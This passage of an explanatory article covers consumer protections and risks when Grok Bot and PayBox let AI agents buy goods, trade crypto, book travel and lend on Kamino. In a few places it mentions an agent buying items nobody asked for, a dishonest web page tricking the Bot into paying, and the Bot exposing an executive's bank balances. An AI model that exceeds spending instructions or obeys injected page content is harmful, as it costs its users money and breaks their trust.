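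Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025). Prepaid accounts can qualify. A shop owner who lets the Bot buy printer paper from a business checking account doesn't have these rights.

The two companies' terms also conflict. Stripe allows users to connect an agent to Link only for personal use, unless it agrees otherwise, while Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* permit customers to use Grok Bot for their "internal business purposes". If both are read literally, almost no purchase satisfies them. Neither company seems likely to enforce its terms against someone buying shoes, since both advertise such purchases, but either could cite them in a dispute.

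### When the Bot exceeds its instructions

The law is less clear when the user's own Bot makes a purchase the user didn't want. Liability under both regulations depends partly on whether someone had authority to use the card or account. That test was written with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card.

Under the official commentary on Regulation E, if a family member or co-worker has the user's card and spends more than the user allowed, the user is fully liable until the user tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Regulation Z leaves whether someone has authority to use a card to state law and other applicable law. Under the usual rule, a person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own behavior would lead a reasonable seller to believe that the person may use the card.

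If the same rules apply to agents, the $90 keyboard is an authorized purchase because the user connected the Bot, asked it to shop and approved spending up to $100. A user who keeps the keyboard also benefits from the purchase, which is another reason the charge would not count as unauthorized.

In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled that people who give their payment details to someone else, or to an AI, are responsible for the resulting payments, even if the agent goes beyond what they intended. The exceptions are when the user has told the bank to stop accepting the agent, or when the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin sees a greater risk in disputes between users and the platforms whose agents start the payments.

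Others are less certain. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them liable for unauthorized and incorrect transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, concluded in a 2026 white paper that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Its members have a financial interest in the question, but it consulted technology companies, merchants, card networks and consumer advocates as well as banks.

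The question is difficult partly because software isn't legally a person. Regulation E doesn't state whether an AI agent can count as someone with authority to move money, according to Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants handle payment disputes. A bank could avoid the problem by treating the Bot as the user's tool and the purchase as the user's own. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's assistant, but that case was about hacking laws and doesn't decide who pays for a purchase.

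Goodwin's view seems stronger for an ordinary mistake, particularly if the user approved the payment by fingerprint in Link. The user gave the Bot the means to pay, whether the law regards it as a tool or a helper. Goodwin's view is less certain if the Bot uses a saved card to buy something nobody asked for, or if a dishonest web page tricks it into paying. In the second case, the user could argue that the fraudster caused the payment. The bank could answer that the user's Bot made it, using access the user had provided.

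Stripe's terms exclude purchases by a connected agent from the protection that Link gives US users against unauthorized transactions. But consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. If a court decided that a Bot's purchase was unauthorized, the user would still have those rights despite Stripe's terms.

As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also said the test for whether someone had authority to use a credit card was untried for AI agents. A user who no longer wants a Bot to spend money should disconnect it in Link, remove saved cards from shops and tell the bank in writing, because under Regulation E that notice can change who bears later losses.

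### Musk's promise to "make you whole"

Musk has publicly offered more protection than any of these terms or laws. On 15 October 2026 he replied to an X user who had sent Grok Bot a photo of a credit card and let it book a flight. Musk wrote that if the Bot made a mistake with a purchase or leaked the user's card, "SpaceX will make you whole". He added that this had "never happened yet".

Musk had said something similar on 26 August, when an X user was thinking about connecting Grok Bot to a bank account to track spending, move money and pay bills. He encouraged the user to try it and promised compensation if the Bot "messes up", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User* (2026).

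Eight days before Musk said it had never happened, Ancell reported that Grok Bot had exposed a chief executive's bank balances to colleagues. That leak didn't involve a card number, so Musk may have been right about cards. But the executive wouldn't have had a claim under the October promise as worded.

The Grok Bot Terms, by contrast, make the customer "solely responsible" for charges that result from a Bot's actions, even actions the customer didn't intend or authorize. The provider offers the actions "as is", with no warranty, and describes approval prompts and automated reviews as aids that may fail. It accepts liability only for losses caused directly by its own gross negligence or willful misconduct, and a Bot buying the wrong item would rarely qualify. The terms contain no procedure for refunding a mistaken purchase.

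A card leak might be treated differently, because the same section preserves the provider's other obligations on personal data. A user whose card photo leaked could rely on those obligations regardless of what Musk had promised.

Some coverage compares the promise with the company's general consumer terms instead. Benzinga reported in August that those terms usually limit liability to $100 or the fees the user has paid, whichever is greater. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), revised on 12 October, cover Grok and the company's other services for individuals and require most disputes to go to courts in two Texas counties. The Grok Bot Terms supplement whichever agreement governs the user's subscription, so a user with a claim may have to read both.

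SpaceX didn't confirm the promise when asked, according to *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), an article from the Argentine technology site RedUSERS. *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), a Brazilian report in Jornal 24 Horas based partly on Business Insider, noted that Musk hadn't explained any limits or said whether he would replace money stolen after a leak. It found no reports of anyone being compensated. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a formal policy or a paid claim.

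Musk's promise could still help a user. He made it in public, so the company would look bad if it refused a small, well-documented claim. A user might also argue in court that they relied on the promise when they let the Bot shop. But the written terms contradict the promise, and a court would have to decide what counts as a mistake and how much the company owes.

Protection would matter most for mistaken purchases. The law already limits a user's loss to $50 if a leak leads to credit card fraud, but a user who returns an unwanted $90 keyboard has no comparable protection against the fees the shop deducts from the refund.

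A user who wants to test the promise can send support a copy of Musk's post, the original instruction and the receipts, and ask for a specific amount. For the keyboard, "whole" could mean the $10 difference in price, the $16 lost on the return or the full $90.

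## Buying crypto and booking travel through PayBox

PayBox is the wallet that MoonPay connects to the Grok chatbot (not Grok Bot). Mistakes in PayBox can cost more than mistakes in a purchase through Link, because a bank can often reverse a card payment that went wrong, but usually nobody can reverse a crypto transfer.

PayBox opened to ChatGPT and Claude users on 29 July 2026 and to Grok users a month later. No independent user test of PayBox in Grok is on record as of early December, so the best evidence of how it works comes from MoonPay, which wants people to use it.

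### Connecting PayBox to Grok

MoonPay's *PayBox*, a support guide, tells users to create a PayBox account first and connect an AI assistant second. The guide covers Claude and ChatGPT. Combined with the instructions that MoonPay published for Grok, the steps are:

1. Sign up on PayBox's website. A separate MoonPay account isn't necessary.
2. Register a passkey.
3. Create a wallet, or import an existing one.
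4. On the connectors page of grok.com, select "New Connector" and then "Custom".
5. Enter "PayBox" as the name and paste in the server address from MoonPay's instructions.
6. Select "Add Connector", sign in to PayBox and authorize the connection.
7. In PayBox, set what Grok may do.
8. Ask Grok, "Is my PayBox connected?"
9. Put money in the wallet.

A new wallet is safer than an imported one because Grok can reach only what the user puts in it. An imported wallet may hold years of savings, and copies of its key may still exist on other devices.

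PayBox calls the permissions for one assistant a grant. The grant sets which wallets the assistant can use, on which blockchains, with which sellers and up to what amount. MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox* recommends starting with one wallet and a low spending limit. Someone who also uses PayBox with Claude should give each assistant its own grant, so they can revoke one assistant's access without affecting the other's.

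The user can fund the wallet by sending crypto from another wallet or by buying it with a card. The first card purchase requires a one-time identity check by MoonPay.

PayBox can also store passwords and identity documents, which it calls secrets. It never gives an assistant the key to a wallet, but it does share secrets in full, either automatically or after the user approves. If a user stores a passport number there to make booking flights easier, Grok will receive the actual number. Card numbers should not be stored as secrets.

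### Turning $100 into PYUSD and then SOL

MoonPay's first sample command is "onramp $100 into PYUSD". "Onramp" means buying crypto with ordinary money, and PYUSD is PayPal's stablecoin. Customers can redeem each token for one dollar. PYUSD exists on several blockchains, including Ethereum and Solana. A user who wants to swap it for SOL should ask for "PYUSD on Solana", because otherwise the tokens may arrive on a different blockchain.

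MoonPay's *Pricing Disclosure* lists these costs for US customers:

| Cost | How MoonPay sets it | On a $100 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoonPay fee | Up to 4.5%, with a minimum of up to $3.99, or $4.50 for customers a partner refers | Up to $4.50 |
| Network fee | Varies with traffic on the blockchain | Shown in the order |
| Ecosystem fee | A percentage that some partners add | Shown in the order |
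| Spread | A markup inside the crypto's price | Not shown separately |

The card's issuer may add its own fee. Eco, a crypto company that compared providers in May 2026, put MoonPay's typical fee at about 3.99% for cards and 1.99% for bank transfers. MoonPay's *Pricing Disclosure* for Europe lists fees of up to 4.5% for cards and up to 1% for bank transfers.

MoonPay hasn't said whether all of these general prices apply in PayBox. Its *How AI agents actually pay for things* advises people to ask what any such wallet charges, but doesn't give a figure for MoonPay's own. Users have to rely on the fees shown before approval.

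If MoonPay takes 4.5% out of the $100 and charges nothing else, the user receives 95.50 PYUSD. The second sample command, "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL", would then exceed the wallet's balance.

The swap could also fail if the wallet has no SOL to pay Solana's transaction fee, which is about $0.00025 according to Chainstack's *x402 protocol for AI agents*. A new wallet that contains only PYUSD has no SOL, so anyone following MoonPay's example in one may need to add some before they can use the wallet to buy SOL. MoonPay tells users whose requests won't go through to check for a small amount of the network's own token.

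Buying SOL directly with the card avoids the problem and saves the cost of a swap. Buying PYUSD first makes sense mainly for someone who wants to keep dollars in the wallet and trade later.

The exchange rate adds another cost. The price of SOL can move between the quote and the trade, and a large order can itself move the price. The difference between the expected and actual price is called slippage. MoonPay hasn't published a slippage limit for PayBox. In its European price list, MoonPay calls the payout on a swap an estimate until it receives the crypto, though swaps that PayBox makes directly on a blockchain may work differently.

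If SOL cost $100 and slippage were 1%, the 95.50 PYUSD would buy about 0.945 SOL, worth $94.55, instead of 0.955 SOL. SOL would have to rise by almost 6% before the user had $100 again, and selling would add further costs.

The minimum fee makes small purchases worse value. A $4.50 minimum would take 9% of the $50 purchase that MoonPay suggests as a first test. PayPal sells PYUSD for one dollar each without a fee and lets customers send it to outside wallets on Solana. A PayPal customer could buy PYUSD there and send it to PayBox, starting with a few dollars to check the address.

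MoonPay's *MoonAgents* advertises stablecoin purchases without fees to users of a separate tool for AI agents, and MoonPay offers swaps without processing fees in its phone app. Neither offer mentions PayBox.

### What the user sees before approving

When Grok asks to make a trade, PayBox notifies the user by phone or on the web. According to MoonPay's guide, the approval screen for a crypto transaction shows:

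- the assistant making the request, and the wallet it wants to use
- the destination address
- the blockchain and the amount
- the contract, which is the program on the blockchain that will carry out the trade, and the function Grok wants to call
- when the request expires

MoonPay's list doesn't include the exchange rate, the fees or the minimum amount of SOL the user could receive. MoonPay says elsewhere that the assistant shows the fees when it prepares a transaction. Some of the most useful figures may therefore appear in Grok's message but not on the approval screen, which does show a contract address that most people can't interpret.

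A better instruction than MoonPay's would be: "Swap 95 PYUSD to SOL on Solana. Before you ask for approval, tell me the exchange rate, all fees and the minimum SOL I will receive." Many crypto exchanges let a trader set such a minimum, and they cancel the swap if the trader would receive less. MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox always sets one.

The user's approval covers only the exact transaction shown on the screen. If Grok changes the amount, the destination or the contract, PayBox requires a new request. This is stricter than Link, where the user approves an amount and the Bot could still spend it on the wrong item. The rule doesn't protect a user who approves a transaction that had the wrong address from the start.

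### Always Ask or Autonomous

At launch, MoonPay (2026) described two permission settings. With Always Ask, the user approves every transaction with a passkey. With Autonomous, the assistant can act without asking, within limits the user chose. MoonPay's support guide also lists a third setting, in which the assistant asks only above a limit.

Both main settings probably work in Grok. Solana Compass' *MoonPay PayBox launches in Grok* and The Paypers' *MoonPay expands PayBox payment tool to Grok* describe both as available there. MoonPay's announcement for Grok mentions passkey approval and user-defined limits but doesn't name either setting. But PayBox checks the permissions itself, so it shouldn't matter which assistant sends the request. Nobody has published an example of an Autonomous trade in Grok, and a user who wants to try one can start with a limit of a few dollars.

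Always Ask depends on the user reading each request carefully. People tend to stop reading approval requests they see often, and a contract address is unlikely to make them start again. The user also has to be available, because a request that arrives while they're asleep will time out and Grok can't make the trade.

Autonomous removes the passkey step for everything within the limits, which also removes several protections that MoonPay advertises. For example, MoonPay says that an attacker who gets into the user's AI account can request transactions but can't approve them. That is true with Always Ask, but with Autonomous the attacker could spend up to the limit without anyone's approval. The attacker still couldn't raise the limit, because changing permissions requires a passkey.

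A limit on the size of each purchase doesn't cap total spending. *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example of restricting PayBox to purchases under $100, which would still allow ten purchases of $99, or $990 in total. MoonPay refers to "spend limits" without explaining whether they apply to each transaction, each day or in total. Until a user has checked this in the settings, the safest way to limit spending is to keep a small balance in the wallet.

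Even a low total doesn't protect against pointless trading. If Grok swapped $100 back and forth ten times and lost 1% on each swap, the user would be down $9.56 without buying anything. Grok can also run jobs on a schedule, so an Autonomous wallet might trade while its owner is asleep, though neither company has confirmed that PayBox works in scheduled jobs.

PayBox emails users a record of what their assistants did. A user who sees something wrong can revoke Grok's grant or use a "kill switch" to cut off every assistant at once. Either step stops new requests. MoonPay recommends asking any wallet provider what happens to a transaction already under way, but it doesn't say what happens to one in PayBox.

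### How PayBox protects the key

Every crypto wallet depends on a private key, a secret number used to produce the signatures needed to move the money. Anyone who has the key can empty the wallet, so if Grok had it, the wallet could not enforce a limit.

PayBox splits the key into pieces through multiparty computation. When the user approves a trade, PayBox uses each piece to produce the signature but never combines the pieces into the whole key, so someone who steals one piece can't sign anything. PayBox keeps the pieces in secure enclaves, isolated areas of a computer's hardware that are meant to keep out even the person who runs the computer.

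MoonPay concludes that neither it nor the AI can move the user's funds alone. That may well be true, but it depends on how many pieces there are and who controls the enclaves, and MoonPay hasn't explained either. The technology comes from Sodot, which MoonPay now owns, so having Sodot hold a piece wouldn't add much independence.

This matters more in Autonomous mode, because the wallet can sign while its owner's phone is switched off. The pieces needed for a signature must therefore be available without the phone, and the user relies on MoonPay's software to block anything outside the limits.

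Users can also export the whole private key from PayBox. This option is part of what makes the wallet self-custodial, and an exported key is a useful backup if PayBox ever closes. But exporting creates a complete key, and a thief who finds it needs no passkey and faces no spending limit.

The Paypers' *MoonPay acquires Sodot and launches institutional platform* lists three security firms, Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Halborn, as auditors of Sodot's platform, which is part of this system. Sodot also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, which concerns whether a company follows its own security procedures over time.

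Those audits came before PayBox existed. At best, they cover how Sodot splits keys and signs transactions. They can't cover the parts MoonPay added later, such as the spending limits and the connection to Grok. No public audit of PayBox itself is on record. The Sodot audits are also hard to find. NCC Group's *Reports*, a selection of its public work, includes four reviews from 2025, none of them of Sodot. Many companies keep their audits private, so this isn't suspicious in itself, but outsiders can't see what the auditors found or whether Sodot fixed any problems.

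Trail of Bits also considers enclaves in general a useful extra layer of protection for split keys, but no substitute for a sound method of splitting and signing. PayBox uses both split keys and enclaves, as that advice suggests, but only someone who has read the code can judge how well.

When MoonPay (2026) announced its purchase of Sodot in April, it credited the company with securing over $50 billion in transactions. By July it was citing more than $50 billion in assets. The April claim is more modest because transaction totals can count the same assets repeatedly. For example, a customer who moves the same $1 million 50 times makes $50 million in transactions.

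### Why nobody can undo a mistaken transfer

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement. Once they accept a signed transaction, which takes less than half a second on Solana, no company can remove it. The sender can get the money back only if someone controls the receiving address and is willing to return it.

If Grok gets one character of an address wrong and sends 95 PYUSD to a stranger, PayBox can't recall the tokens because, according to MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs*, it controls permissions and doesn't process payments. Stablecoin issuers can sometimes freeze tokens, but they do this mainly for courts and the police and are unlikely to do it over a typing error.

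Disputing the card payment that bought the PYUSD probably won't work, because MoonPay delivered the PYUSD and the mistake happened afterwards. If a thief used the card to buy the crypto, the usual rules on unauthorized charges should still help.

The simplest precaution is to send a few dollars first, which costs almost nothing on Solana, and check with the recipient before sending the rest. It also helps to compare the whole address on the approval screen with the original, not with the copy in Grok's message.

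Moving crypto between blockchains can go wrong in more ways. MoonPay's sample command is "bridge funds to Robinhood Chain", which moves crypto to a network from the brokerage Robinhood. Tokens can't move directly between blockchains, so a bridge typically locks them on the first network and then issues or releases an equivalent amount on the second.

If the bridge stalls between those two steps, the money has left one wallet balance without reaching the other. MoonPay admits that when a transaction with several steps fails partway through, it can be hard to know where the money is. The user should ask Grok for the name of the bridge before approving, and afterwards for the transaction hash, an identifier anyone can look up on the blockchain's public record.

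Even after a successful bridge, the user can't make their next transaction unless they have some of the new network's own token to pay for it, just as they need SOL on Solana.

### How x402 pays for a restaurant deposit

PayBox also uses crypto to pay for bookings, through the x402 standard. Base's *Pay for services with x402* explains the exchange between an agent and a seller, and the developer Achmedovas describes how the same exchange fits inside a hotel booking on another service. For a $20 restaurant deposit paid through PayBox, it would look roughly like this:

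1. Grok asks the booking service for a table for two at 7 p.m.
2. The service replies with code 402 ("payment required") and a bill: $20, in which stablecoin, on which blockchain, to which address and by when.
3. PayBox checks Grok's permissions and, with Always Ask, requests the user's approval.
4. The wallet signs a payment for exactly that amount.
5. Grok's request goes to the service again, this time with the signed payment attached.
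6. A facilitator, a company that handles this step for the seller, submits the payment to the blockchain.
7. The service books the table and returns a confirmation.

In Achmedovas's hotel example, the payment settles in about two seconds. The buyer needs no account with the seller and never types in a card number.

PayBox adds the approval in the third step; it is not part of x402. Achmedovas's version completes the payment without involving the user, but MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes a wallet that shows the user the amount, network and recipient, then waits for approval.

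Coinbase created the standard. The Linux Foundation now governs it, with backing from more than 20 organizations, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, according to The Block's *MoonPay launches PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026).

Wide support doesn't guarantee that a particular booking will work. The payment steps above don't include refunds, so if the service takes the $20 and then finds that the table is no longer available, it has to send the money back as a new payment.

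### Which services take the bookings

The Block named three services connected to PayBox at launch: AgentRes for restaurants, Brij for flights and Purch for shopping. Before the launch, Roberts reported that users could pay Resy, a reservation service, to hold a table. AgentRes may pass bookings on to Resy, or plans may have changed since that report.

Nobody has published a separate list of services for Grok, but it connects to PayBox's server as the other assistants do, so the same services are probably available. MoonPay warned soon after the launch that the choice of sellers was still small and that anyone hoping to shop the whole internet would be disappointed.

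In principle, PayBox can pay any seller that accepts x402. One such seller is Travala, which offers more than 2.2 million hotels, according to The Block's *Travala unveils agentic AI travel protocol with gasless USDC payments on Base* (2026). But Grok also has to be able to find Travala and make a booking there, and neither MoonPay nor Travala has announced that Grok can do this.

MoonPay's sample command for travel is "book my flight", which doesn't specify the route, date or budget. A safer version would be: "Find a nonstop flight from Austin to Denver on 12 March, arriving before noon, for no more than $250 with one checked bag. Show me the airline, the fare rules and who sells the ticket. Don't pay until I reply." The name on the ticket has to match the traveler's identity document, so the user should check the spelling before approving.

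After paying, the user should look up the booking reference on the airline's website, or call the restaurant. A confirmation in a Grok chat doesn't prove that the airline has issued a ticket.

### Who handles changes and cancellations

MoonPay hasn't said who deals with changes, cancellations or refunds for bookings made through PayBox. Before the launch, Roberts noted that it was unclear how PayBox would respond to mistaken or fraudulent purchases. MoonPay has since partly answered this on its support pages, where it tells users to contact their card provider about card payments and says that payments from a crypto wallet can't be reversed.

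The user therefore has to contact whoever sold the booking. For a flight, that is probably Brij. Airlines often send passengers who booked through an agency back to that agency for changes, so the airline may not be able to help even if its rules allow the change. A restaurant can usually cancel a reservation, but either the restaurant or AgentRes may be holding the deposit.

Suppose Grok books a $250 flight for the wrong day and the user approves it. If the fare allows changes, the user pays any change fee and the difference in price. If it doesn't, the user has probably lost the $250. A refund might come in stablecoins, as a credit or not at all, so it's better to ask before paying.

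### Why a stored card may not be an option yet

Paying by card would let travelers dispute a charge. MoonPay announced in July that users could add cards to PayBox and that the payments would run through Visa's system for AI agents. That system is presumably Visa Intelligent Commerce, which, according to Grigera Naón, replaces the card number with a substitute number called a tokenized credential.

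In MoonPay's design, the user stores a card and Grok never sees its number. When Grok wants to buy something, PayBox gives it a payment token or a one-time virtual card. PayBox can restrict the token or virtual card to one seller, amount and currency, and give it an expiry date. The seller charges it, and the purchase is billed to the user's real card. This is similar to Link's single-use card.

However, stored cards don't seem to be available yet. On 27 November, MoonPay's support guide still described them as coming in a future release, and the FAQs put them in "Phase 2". The guide is better evidence than the announcement because it is more recent and tells customers what they can do.

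A user can still buy crypto for the wallet with a card, but that purchase is separate from the booking. If a user buys $250 of stablecoins by card and Grok spends them on a flight, the card issuer sees a completed crypto purchase. If the airline then cancels, the issuer has little reason to treat the charge as payment for something that wasn't delivered. For an expensive trip, it is safer for the user to let Grok find the flight and then book it directly with a credit card.

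### Where PayBox is available

PayBox is available everywhere except in sanctioned countries, which MoonPay doesn't list. Some of its features have tighter limits:

| Feature | Where it works |
| --- | --- |
| PayBox account | Worldwide, except sanctioned countries |
| Buying crypto from MoonPay | More than 160 countries and all 50 US states, according to Eco |
| Buying PYUSD from MoonPay | MoonPay's supported countries except Canada, as of October 2024 |
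| Lending through Kamino | Not in the US, UK, EU or Australia |

The exception for Canada comes from The Block's *PayPal stablecoin PYUSD now purchasable on MoonPay in all supported countries* (2024) and may be out of date. A Canadian who can't buy PYUSD can try USDC, another dollar stablecoin. Someone in a country where MoonPay doesn't sell crypto can still open a PayBox account, but has to fund it from another wallet.

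PayBox works with Solana, Ethereum and several Ethereum-compatible networks, including Base, Arbitrum and Polygon. It doesn't support Bitcoin, so a Grok user who wants to buy Bitcoin needs a different wallet.

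## Lending and borrowing crypto from a Grok chat

A Grok user with a PayBox wallet can lend crypto for interest, or borrow against crypto they own. Both services come from Kamino, the largest lending platform on the Solana blockchain. MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) gives "lend $500 USDC on Kamino" and "borrow against my SOL" as sample commands. MoonPay announced the feature on 27 August, and Solana Compass reported that it reached Grok four days later.

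The loans are the same ones Kamino offers on its own website. PayBox only replaces the website with a text prompt, as Solana Compass' *MoonPay Adds Kamino Finance to PayBox* points out.

### Where lending is barred

Users in the US, the UK, the EU and Australia can't lend or borrow through PayBox, although the wallet works almost everywhere. Grigera Naón mentioned these exclusions only for ChatGPT and Claude, but Solana Compass confirmed that they also apply in Grok.

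MoonPay hasn't given a reason. It has said that availability may vary by product, jurisdiction and asset, according to The Paypers' *MoonPay integrates Kamino into PayBox for AI transactions*.

Regulation is the obvious explanation, though the UK at least doesn't ban such loans outright. *Coinbase Launches Crypto-Backed USDC Loans in the UK* (Miller, 2026) reports that Coinbase began offering UK customers USDC loans against bitcoin and ether in April 2026. MoonPay may lack a permission that Coinbase has, or may have decided that one isn't worth getting.

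### What happens to the $500

After the user approves the deposit with a passkey, it works like this:

1. PayBox sends 500 USDC to a pool that holds the USDC of many lenders.
2. The user's wallet receives kUSDC, a token that represents a share of the pool.
3. Borrowers take USDC from the pool and pay interest into it, so each kUSDC becomes worth more USDC.
4. When the user withdraws, Kamino exchanges the kUSDC for the original deposit plus interest.

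Kamino charges no fee for deposits or withdrawals, though each transaction costs a little SOL.

Kamino requires borrowers to deposit collateral, which is crypto worth more than the loan, instead of checking their identity or credit history. Some borrow to get dollars without selling their SOL. Others use the loan to buy more of the crypto they deposited, which increases both their gains and their losses.

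Kamino has several USDC pools, and the sample command doesn't specify one. The Main Market lends against major tokens such as SOL, while the Altcoins Market accepts more volatile ones. Kamino also offers vaults, in which a manager called a curator spreads deposits over several pools. The yield Kamino displays for a vault can include rewards in its own token, KMNO, whose price can fall.

A clearer instruction would be: "Lend 500 USDC at the variable rate in Kamino's Main Market. Before you ask for approval, tell me the current rate, how much of it comes from reward tokens, and how much USDC is available to withdraw."

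### How much the lender earns

Kamino calculates the rate as follows:

**Lender's rate = borrowers' rate × share of the pool lent out × (1 − Kamino's cut)**

In the Main Market, Kamino keeps 15% of the interest on USDC loans, according to Kamino's *How interest rates work*. In the Altcoins Market it keeps 20%.

The latest published averages come from Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), which Kamino paid for. At the end of June, stablecoin borrowers on Kamino paid 4.52% a year and lenders earned 2.38%. With a 15% cut, those figures imply that borrowers had taken about 62% of the money:

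4.52% × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.38%

At that rate, $500 earns $11.90 in a year. If the user bought the USDC by card and MoonPay charged its maximum general fee of 4.5%, the fee would be $22.50, or almost two years' interest. Lending therefore makes more sense for someone who already has USDC.

Kamino's documentation uses more generous figures. One example assumes that borrowers pay 12% interest and have borrowed 80% of the pool, which gives lenders 8.16%, more than three times the June average. Another example leaves out Kamino's cut.

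The interest rate changes constantly. Kamino's software raises it as borrowers take more of a pool, slowly at first and then very steeply. In an example from Kamino's *Interest Rates*, borrowers pay 5% when they have taken 80% of the pool, but 53.3% when they have taken 85%. Lenders earn 38.5% at that point, but a rate that high is unlikely to last because it should attract new deposits while the cost of borrowing pushes borrowers to repay.

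Kamino also offers fixed rates for set terms, but those lenders can't withdraw on demand before the term ends.

### Borrowing $600 against 10 SOL

The main measure of a loan's safety is its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the debt divided by the value of the collateral. Kamino lets users borrow USDC worth up to about 75% of their SOL collateral. If the LTV later rises above a higher limit, called the liquidation threshold, other people can repay part of the debt and take some of the SOL in return. This threshold is 80% in Kamino's worked example for SOL, but it can vary between markets.

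Suppose a user deposits 10 SOL when each costs $100, and borrows 600 USDC:

| Price of SOL | Value of 10 SOL | LTV | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $1,000 | 60% | The user could still borrow more |
| $80 | $800 | 75% | The user can't borrow more |
| $75 | $750 | 80% | Any further fall allows liquidation |
| $71.45 | $714.50 | 84% | Liquidation is under way |

With a threshold of 75% instead, liquidation would begin just below $80.

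These prices are realistic. The price ticker on InsideBitcoins' *Lending protocols by Value Locked* showed SOL at $99.63 on 30 October 2026, and the ticker on Basis Desk's *Jupiter Adds Bullish Stock as Collateral on Solana* (2026) showed it at $71.45 on 16 November. A user who took out this loan at the end of October would have faced liquidation within three weeks.

Liquidation happens in rounds, each closing at most 10% of the loan. If SOL fell to $74, a liquidator could repay $60 of the debt and take $60 of SOL plus a penalty. Kamino's penalty starts at 0.1% and rises to as much as 10% the longer the loan stays over the threshold.

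At 0.1%, the liquidator takes $60.06 of SOL. The remaining debt is $540 against $679.94 of collateral, an LTV of 79.4%, so liquidation stops unless the price falls further. At 10%, the liquidator takes $66 of SOL, which leaves the LTV at 80.1% and allows another liquidation.

The penalty can be the smaller part of the loss. In the first case it is only six cents, but the borrower has given up about 0.81 SOL at a low price. If SOL then returned to $100, the SOL that paid off $60 of debt would be worth $81.

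Interest also brings liquidation closer. At 4.52%, the $600 debt grows to about $627 in a year, which raises the liquidation price from $75 to about $78.39. A jump in the borrowing rate would speed this up.

If the user borrows less, the price of SOL can fall further before liquidation begins. With a $300 loan against the same 10 SOL, liquidation would begin only if SOL fell below $37.50. Borrowing a riskier token than USDC leaves less room for a fall, because Kamino can count the debt at more than its market value. In Kamino's example, a loan in the token BONK counts at double its market value.

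Kamino can also change its terms, which could help or hurt borrowers. It cut its liquidation penalties by 90% after a competitor, Jupiter Lend, attracted over $490 million within a week of launching, according to SolanaFloor's *Kamino Drops Liquidation Penalties 90%*.

### When lenders can't withdraw

A lender can withdraw only money that borrowers haven't taken. If they have taken everything, the lender has to wait until someone repays or makes a new deposit. Kamino's claim that idle money "guarantees lenders can exit at any time" is therefore too strong, and Kamino acknowledges this limit on other pages.

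Lenders came close to this in April 2026, when an attacker stole about $280 million from Kelp DAO, a crypto project based mainly on other blockchains. Worried lenders withdrew their money from unrelated platforms. Borrowers had taken close to 100% of the money in many of Kamino's main pools, according to SolanaFloor's *$280M Kelp DAO Exploit Forces DeFi Liquidity Crunch* (2026).

Conditions were worse at Aave, a rival that PayBox has also supported for earning interest, according to Crowdfund Insider's *MoonPay Adds Kamino to PayBox, Letting ChatGPT and Claude Manage Solana Lending*. Three of Aave's stablecoin pools had almost no available money for four days. Kiln, whose customers lend through Aave, warned them that withdrawals might fail. NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company, noted that borrowing costs could quadruple without notice, even for a borrower with sound collateral and no connection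 to the stolen asset.

Lenders earn high interest while they wait, but that is little comfort to someone who needs the $500 for rent.

### How a lender can lose the deposit

Bad debt is what remains unpaid when a borrower's collateral sells for less than the loan. Kamino spreads the loss across all lenders in the pool. If a pool of $10 million has $500,000 of bad debt, each lender loses 5%, so a $500 deposit loses $25, or about two years' interest at the June rate.

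Kamino reports no bad debt since it began. According to Blockworks, SOL fell 34.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and liquidators took $41.7 million of collateral during the February drop without leaving lenders a loss. Kamino also survived a sharp fall in June. These figures don't cover the November fall.

If ordinary liquidations fail, Kamino can force borrowers to reduce their loans. According to Kamino's *Auto-Deleverage*, borrowers first get a 72-hour warning, and Kamino has never used this power. Even a large platform can run short of funds. NYDIG reported estimates of $123 million to $230 million in bad debt at Aave after the Kelp DAO theft, more than Aave's insurance could cover.

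A software fault could cause a larger loss, because an attacker who finds one may be able to empty a pool. Kamino's *Security* lists 18 outside audits and four formal verifications, which prove mathematically that the code follows certain rules, such as that nobody can borrow more than their collateral allows. Elsewhere, Kamino counts 20 security reports from six firms, with no critical vulnerabilities. It also offers up to $1.5 million to anyone who reports a serious flaw, and Immunefi's *Kamino* (2025) lists the same maximum.

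This is much more public evidence than exists for PayBox, but the newest report on Kamino's security page dates from October 2025, ten months before MoonPay connected Kamino to PayBox. Kamino says outside firms keep reviewing its code as it changes, but those reviews don't show whether Grok and PayBox will send Kamino the right instruction.

USDC could also lose its fixed value. If it fell to 95 cents, 500 USDC would be worth $475 even if every borrower repaid in full. A fall in a stablecoin used as collateral could also cause bad debt, although Kamino keeps its markets separate so that losses in one don't spread to the others.

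Government deposit insurance doesn't cover any of this. In the US, for example, the crypto company Abra told customers that federal deposit insurance didn't protect their digital assets, according to terms in a file from the Alaska Department of Commerce. Curators of Kamino's vaults can put up their own money as a buffer, but they don't have to. Anyone who can earn 2.4% in an insured savings account has little reason to take these risks for the June rate.

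### What a passkey can't do once a loan is open

With Always Ask, Grok needs the user's passkey to open a loan, borrow more or withdraw the collateral. The passkey can't prevent a liquidation, because once a loan crosses the threshold, anyone can liquidate it without the borrower's approval. Automated programs constantly watch for such loans, and Kamino gives borrowers no grace period.

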